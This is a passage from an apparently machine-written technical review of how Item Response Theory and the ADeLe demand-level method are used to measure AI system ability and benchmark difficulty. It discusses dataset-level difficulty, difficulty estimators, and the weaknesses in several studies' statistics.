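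The slopes are estimated from few points. The researchers wanted at least four difficulty groups of at least ten items each, which would take 40 games, but only 37 Atari games had positive discrimination. Nearly flat items with extreme difficulties also cause a problem, because they fall in the outermost groups even though success on them hardly depends on ability.

Comparisons of individual controllers partly supported the measure. AIJim, a variant of a search method that does well in several related domains, had high generality but low regularity. NovTea, a planning method with tuning specific to the competition, had high regularity and medium-to-low generality. Both results fit what one would expect from the designs, but these two examples were picked after the fact.

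Generality also depends on the population of agents, because it relies on IRT difficulty. The researchers would have preferred a difficulty derived from the tasks themselves. They also warned of a circularity, because if every agent were perfectly general, every item would discriminate perfectly, and vice versa. An organiser could therefore make agents look more general by deleting the games with low discrimination, but those games may be the ones that expose a narrow set of agents. In that case, it may be better to add more games of the same unusual kind.

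They also cautioned that many small variations of one problem distort the estimates, especially of generality, because agents can specialise in those variations. Their own data has this weakness. The 154 competition items came from at most 49 games, so many items were different versions of the same games.

### Whole datasets as items

The 2016 paper on classifiers left the analysis of whole datasets for later work, and a footnote in *β³-IRT* mentions that a dataset could be an item with its own difficulty. Researchers outside VRAIN carried out the studies that followed this up. Prudêncio took part in two of them, with colleagues almost all in Brazil.

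The larger one, *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* (Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues, 2025), treats 509 classification datasets as items and 95 classifiers as respondents. It estimates each dataset's difficulty and discrimination from how well the classifiers performed on it. Classifiers that did better on hard datasets received higher ability estimates. Prudêncio's co-authors worked at other Brazilian institutions, except for one at the University of Bristol.

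When the dataset is the item, its difficulty is a position on the scale of classifier ability. A dataset is hard if the only classifiers that do well on it also do well on other hard datasets. A dataset can therefore contain hard instances and still look easy. If nine tenths of its instances are trivial and every classifier gets the rest wrong, all the classifiers will score about 90%. The result also depends on the performance measure, because a classifier that always gives the most common answer can have high accuracy on an unbalanced dataset.

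Cardoso and colleagues used a different definition in their 2025 study of 60 datasets from OpenML-CC18. Their items were still instances, and a dataset's difficulty was the average of *b* over its instances. Only ten datasets averaged above zero, so they concluded that about a sixth of the benchmark was truly challenging. But five of those ten had negative average discrimination, which makes an average of *b* hard to interpret.

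Song and Flach (2021), working in Bristol, argued in *Efficient and Robust Model Benchmarks with Item Response Theory and Adaptive Testing* that negative discrimination should be rarer when each item is a whole dataset. Strong classifiers may fail on odd instances, but ordinary instances outnumber them, so better classifiers should still do better overall. If the features contain almost no information about the class, all classifiers will do about equally badly and discrimination will be near zero.

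*Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (2023) swaps the roles, treating datasets as respondents and algorithms as items. The trait estimated for each dataset is then its easiness, an average of the algorithms' rescaled scores on it that gives more weight to the more discriminating algorithms. Difficulty is the negative of easiness. Three studies can therefore give the same dataset three "difficulties" that measure different things.

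### Choosing a smaller benchmark

A small set of datasets that ranks classifiers as well as a large collection does would save a lot of computation. To look for such a set, Cardoso and colleagues ran a tournament between classifiers, with each dataset as a round. In each pairing, the classifier with the higher expected number of right answers under the IRT model won. They then converted the results into ratings with Glicko-2, a rating system for chess players. They ran the tournament on all 60 datasets in two different orders, and on four sets of 30 chosen by how much difficulty or discrimination varied among a dataset's instances.

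| Classifier | All 60, rising discrimination | All 60, rising difficulty | 30 with least varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal (always right) | 1799 | 1629 | 1975 |
| SVM | 1734 | 1708 | 1744 |
| Neural network | 1700 | 1611 | 1762 |
| Random forest | 1697 | 1709 | 1809 |
| Pessimal (always wrong) | 1064 | 1291 | 948 |

With the set of 30, the optimal classifier ranked first and the pessimal one last, and the ratings were more widely spread. Cardoso and colleagues concluded that half of the benchmark could evaluate classifiers about as well as the whole, as they had reported in the 2021 version of the study.

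The table gives weaker support than this suggests. The first two columns use the same datasets in a different order, yet the optimal classifier falls from first place to third. This happens because the second column puts the hardest datasets last, and their many negative-discrimination instances lower its rating. Datasets with more varied difficulty also tended to be harder, so the favoured set of 30 leaves out many hard cases. The optimal classifier came sixth on the 30 datasets with the most varied difficulty. The random forest overtook the SVM in the smaller set, but their 95% ranges overlap (roughly 1729 to 1889 and 1667 to 1820). A stronger test would check whether the chosen half correctly ranks classifiers that weren't used to choose it.

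Song and Flach proposed choosing datasets separately for each new classifier, as an adaptive test chooses questions for each examinee. Their method always picks the dataset expected to provide the most information about the classifier's ability, given its results so far. In the 2PL model, the usual measure of information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of success. An item with *a* = 2 provides 1 unit when the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.36 when it is 90%. Since performance on a dataset is a continuous score, they had to adapt the model and approximate the information by random sampling. They also tested a measure that averages over a range of abilities around the current estimate, which helps early on, when that estimate may be far off. Skipping a dataset can save more computation than skipping a single instance, because each additional dataset requires training the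 classifier again.

Pereira and colleagues built two fixed benchmarks of 30 datasets, one for diversity and one for difficulty, as an alternative to the common practice of picking datasets at random from public repositories. The diverse one appears to be on OpenML as Mantovani's *IRT Diverse Dataset Benchmark* (2024). It includes "ilpd", the liver dataset that Cardoso and colleagues thought might be unsuitable for a benchmark, so the two approaches can lead to different choices about which datasets to keep.

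Running 95 classifiers on each new dataset to place it on the scale would take a lot of computation. Pereira and colleagues therefore trained a regression model to predict a dataset's IRT parameters from measures of its complexity, without fitting the IRT model again.

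## 2022 to 2026: predicting difficulty and measuring ability without a population

A new instance has no IRT difficulty until many systems have attempted it. Pereira and colleagues' regression model avoids this problem for whole datasets, as VRAIN researchers had already done for single instances. In *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues on evaluating language-processing systems, Hernández-Orallo described the lack of difficulties for new instances as critical for AI. He gave equal weight to the problem that a system's estimated ability can change when other systems join or leave the comparison.

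IRT can't predict whether a system will succeed on a new instance without a difficulty for that instance. IRT's dependence on other systems causes the most trouble in adversarial testing, where benchmark builders keep the problems that current systems fail. Suppose two systems each solve 80 of 100 problems and fail on different ones. If the builders keep only the 20 problems that the first system failed, the first scores 0% and the second 100%, although they did equally well on the full set.

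Hernández-Orallo referred to *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Behzad Mehrbakhsh and Martínez-Plumed. Controlling for difficulty means comparing systems on equally hard problems, because a system's average score falls when a benchmark's builders add hard ones. If the measure of difficulty comes from the results of the systems being compared, a problem counts as hard partly because one of them failed it, and the reasoning is circular.

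### Predicting the difficulty of a new instance

Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, presented a method for new instances at the AAAI conference in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Collect the right and wrong answers of at least ten varied systems on a benchmark, and fit the 1PL model to get each instance's difficulty.
2. Train a regression model to predict that difficulty from the instance's own features, such as its pixels or its text.
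3. Apply the regression model, called a difficulty estimator, to new instances. No system has to attempt them.

They tested the estimator on 18 benchmarks. The rank correlation in the table measures how well it ordered instances it had not trained on. A value of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Benchmarks | Input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 described by a list of features | Features | 0.65 to 0.90, mean 0.79 |
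| MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), UMIST (faces) | Pixels | 0.91, 0.96, 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) | Pixels | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| IMDb and SST-2 (film reviews) | Text | At best 0.18 and 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10 and the two text benchmarks, the estimator's errors were larger than if it had given every instance the average difficulty. The text benchmarks had only 872 instances each, with 12 and 10 systems. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found no easy explanation for the failure on CIFAR-10.

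The results on the 12 feature-based benchmarks are good, but rank correlation makes them look somewhat better than they are. The typical error was about 0.7 standard deviations, so the estimators accounted for roughly half of the variation in difficulty. Three of the benchmarks had raw results that were not simply right or wrong, and the researchers converted them to pass or fail by comparing each result with the median for that item. Taken literally, this method makes about half of the systems succeed on each item unless many results tie, so the items should hardly differ in difficulty. The correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 on these three benchmarks are therefore hard to interpret.

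The 2016 paper proposed using system characteristic curves to choose a classifier for each case. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted these curves for a letter-recognition benchmark, using estimated difficulties for the 30% of instances they had held out. The random forest was best at every difficulty, so switching between classifiers would not have helped. Three of the other classifiers improved at the highest estimated difficulties, which suggests that the estimates were less reliable there.

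### Why 1PL difficulty was easier to predict than average error

On the 12 feature-based benchmarks, the researchers also trained estimators to predict other measures of difficulty. The mean rank correlation was 0.79 for 1PL difficulty, 0.76 for 2PL difficulty and 0.65 for average error (the share of systems that fail on an instance), and the researchers recommended 1PL.

They argued that IRT was better than average error because a single odd system, which fails on easy instances and solves hard ones, can make average error unstable, while IRT gives more weight to systems that behave as expected. 2PL does weight systems this way, but 1PL does not, because its estimate of an instance's difficulty depends only on how many systems solved it. If every system has attempted every instance and the researchers fit them all together, 1PL difficulty ranks the instances exactly as average error does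 and adds no information about them.

The advantage must therefore come from the scale or from the filtering. If all systems had ability zero, 1PL difficulty would be the logarithm of the odds of error. An increase in error from 1% to 5% would raise the difficulty by 1.65, while an increase from 45% to 49% would raise it by only 0.16. Both increases are 0.04 in average error. Training a regression model on average error therefore does little to make it separate instances that almost every system solves, and many benchmarks consist mostly of such instances.

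The researchers removed instances with difficulties outside the range from −6 to 6, mostly ones that every system had solved. The paper's text reports that this removed no more than 0.5% of instances for 1PL, but one of its plots shows up to 3.36%. Losses this small are unlikely to explain the largest gap, on a benchmark of handwritten digits, where the correlation was 0.65 for 1PL and −0.02 for average error. The scale is the more likely cause. If so, training on the log odds of average error might work equally well without an IRT model.

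### Adversarial changes, watermarks and blur

If a strong system fails on instances that the estimator rates as easy, something unusual may have happened to the input. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 MNIST digits that neither the classifier nor the estimator had trained on. They made adversarial versions, altered to fool the classifier, and versions with a watermark that gave away the right answer. They also blurred the digits at three levels of intensity.

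| Version of the 1,000 digits | Mean estimated difficulty | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.07 | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | −2.77 | 100% |
| Watermarked | −3.09 | 0% |
| Light blur | −3.05 | 0.8% |
| Medium blur | −2.75 | 17.0% |
| Heavy blur | −2.45 | 76.5% |

The estimator rated the adversarial digits almost as easy as the originals, yet the classifier got every adversarial digit wrong. For the blurred digits, by contrast, the estimated difficulty rose along with the error. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggested raising an alarm when the error is far from what the IRT formula predicts for the estimated difficulty.

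The rise in difficulty for blur is in the right direction but much too small. In the 1PL model, a classifier with an error of 0.2% at difficulty −3.07 has an ability of about 3.14. At −2.45, its expected error is 0.4%, but its actual error was 76.5%. The alarm would therefore go off for heavy blur as well as for an attack, and the user could not tell which had occurred. It would not detect the watermark, because the watermark removed only two errors in 1,000.

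The estimator also produces difficulty estimates for inputs to which the original task does not apply. When the researchers gave the MNIST estimator 1,000 pictures of clothing, the average estimated difficulty was −2.75, the same as for moderately blurred digits. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that the system was built for that kind of input.

### Rating the demands of a task

A difficulty estimator can rate a new instance without other systems' results on it, but it was trained on difficulty values derived from such results. Removing this dependence requires a measure of difficulty that isn't based on how other systems perform.

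Lalor and colleagues' tutorial uses addition to show what makes an item difficult. The sum 316184915 + 269435716 is hard, while 111111111 + 333333333 is easy, though it has as many digits, because it involves no carrying and the digits repeat. In the linear logistic test model, an extension of IRT from the 1970s, experts rate each item on demands such as carrying, and the item's difficulty is a weighted sum of the ratings. This lets the model place new items on the difficulty scale, but it still estimates the weights from a population and gives each respondent only one ability.

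*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need a population of AI systems at all. Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed co-wrote the preprint, which Nature published in April 2026. The method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 written rubrics, each describing the levels of one demand from 0 to 5+. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

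OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 20 benchmarks. A question about another person's false belief, for example, might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A new instance has demand levels as soon as GPT-4o has rated it, which deals with the first of the two problems.

To deal with the second, Zhou and colleagues estimated each system's abilities from its own results alone. For knowledge of the natural sciences, the procedure is as follows:

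1. Keep the instances on which no other demand has a higher level than natural-science knowledge.
2. Calculate the system's success rate at each level.
3. Fit a falling logistic curve to these rates.
4. Take the area under the curve as the ability. If the curve starts near 100%, this is close to the level at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

For Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, this gave an ability of 4.3. Its accuracy on the roughly 3,800 instances used was 62%. If someone repeated the 699 instances at level 5 another 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 would stay the same, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 would not change.

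Zhou and colleagues compared this repetition to adversarial testing, but it is a milder change. Repeating all the level-5 instances changes only the mix of levels, whereas adversarial selection also changes which instances represent a level. Demand levels correct for the first change but not the second. For example, if a benchmark builder kept only the level-5 instances that Llama failed, Llama's success rate at that level would drop to zero and its estimated ability would fall.

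### What ADeLe keeps from IRT and what it drops

ADeLe keeps the logistic curve and the convention that a system's ability is the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success. Its system characteristic curve has two parameters, like a 2PL curve, but the slope describes the system rather than the item, as in the group's measure of generality.

ADeLe drops the joint estimation of difficulties and abilities from many systems' results. It replaces the guessing parameter with a separate rating of how hard the answer is to guess. It also doesn't estimate discrimination for each item, so it can't use negative discrimination to find wrong labels. Its demand ratings don't reveal them either, because a question makes the same demands whether its answer key is right or wrong.

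The scale still refers to a population, but of humans rather than AI systems. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can solve an item at level *l*, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Human abilities change far more slowly than the set of available AI systems, so the human population is a more stable reference point. The proportions rest on judgment, however, because the researchers did not test samples of thousands of people.

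The fit also includes an artificial point at level 20, where the researchers assume that success is zero, and gives it half of the total weight. This point hardly affects a curve that already falls steeply, but it pulls a flat curve down, so ability estimates are less certain where success depends little on the rated demand.

### Predicting success on new tasks

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict success on a question from its 18 demand levels and its guessability rating. They compared this with two predictors that used the question's text: a random forest given a numerical summary of the words, and a small Llama model they fine-tuned for the task. The preprint reports the chance that a predictor rates a random success above a random failure; guessing would give 0.5. Averages across the 15 language models give more weight to the more accurate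 ones.

| Test instances from | Demand levels | Word summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks as the training data | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, demand levels did no better than the fine-tuned model, although they gave more accurate probabilities. They did better on new benchmarks, the case that matters most for deployment, but the results varied between models. The figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, while the figure for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attributed such declines to missing combinations of demands in the training data and a shortage of very hard instances.

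These figures support the demand levels more than the abilities, because the random forest never uses a system's ability. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) test the abilities more directly with a simple formula. It compares each of a system's 18 abilities with the instance's demand on that dimension and averages the resulting chances of success. The best of three versions of the formula scored 0.76, well above guessing but below the forest's 0.84 on familiar tasks.

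The supplement also shows how much of the prediction comes from features other than cognitive demands. The forest scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks when it used only ratings of how unusual, long and guessable an instance was. Without those three ratings, it scored 0.83 and 0.73. Most of the predictive information therefore comes from the remaining ratings, though some of it overlaps with length and unfamiliarity.

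### Objections to the rubrics

Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that demand levels can't be checked against a true value and that human ratings are not a gold standard either. In support of the levels, they argued that people can apply the rubrics consistently and that the levels predict success. Five coauthors rated a sample of 900 cases, with three raters per case, and their average agreement was 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Because these raters had worked on the study, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be. Accurate prediction also doesn't prove that the levels are correct, because a rubric could predict failures well while measuring something other than the ability it names.

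A second objection is that a language model assigns the levels. The researchers replied that people could not do it at this scale. Their raters took 30 to 60 minutes to apply one rubric to 50 instances, so all 289,944 ratings would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the consensus of the human raters at 0.86 on the same index. But GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, and the one whose successes the demand levels predicted best. Its ratings may partly reflect which instances are hard for it. The effect can't be large, since the levels predicted the successes of Llama-3.1-405B almost as well (0.87, compared with 0.88).

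The third objection concerns the choice of instances for each curve. An instance at level 5 for natural-science knowledge may also be at level 5 for logical reasoning, so a failure on it doesn't show which ability was lacking. Zhou and colleagues replied that instances with only one demand are rare, and that covering every combination of levels would take 6¹⁹ instances, or about 600 trillion. Their rule uses most of the battery. They acknowledge in the Nature supplement that the rule makes the curves depend on how demands happen to be correlated in the battery, and that the curves may be poorly calibrated when instances mix many demands.

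This concern arose in practice with spatial reasoning. Among instances where spatial reasoning was the dominant demand, higher demand levels were not associated with lower success, although they were for the other 17 demands. The rubric may not be at fault, because the battery has few instances with high spatial demands, but the spatial ability scores deserve little confidence.

### When a population is still useful

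Researchers outside the group still fit population-dependent IRT to language models. Denis Federiakin (2025), for example, used it to improve the rankings on a public leaderboard. Dependence on the population does little harm when ranking a fixed set of models on a fixed benchmark, because the purpose is to compare those models with each other. IRT also needs fewer answers from each new model than ADeLe, whose reduced battery still has 6,179 instances. Zhou and colleagues note that others have used IRT to pick a small, informative part of a benchmark and estimate a new model's score on the rest.

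Finding faulty questions also requires a population of models. Land and Bikel's audit relied on cases where the strongest models disagreed with the answer key, a pattern that cannot be seen in a single model's results.

Depending on a population is hardest to justify when comparing systems over time. Zhou and colleagues point to two studies that looked for common factors behind language models' benchmark scores. One found three factors and the other, only months later, found one, most likely because it used a different sample of models. Demand levels are better suited to tracking progress across generations, assessing one system without comparing it to others, and predicting whether it can handle a new task.

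Old items can link successive IRT scales only while they still separate the systems. Once every new model solves them, they can't be used to tell which model is better. ADeLe has a similar problem at the top of its scale. The strongest model in the study, o1, solved 84% of the battery, and abilities above 5 are extrapolated from a curve with very few instances in that range. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for the instances that now receive the top rating. Existing ratings below 5 would stay the same, so older systems would not need new scores.
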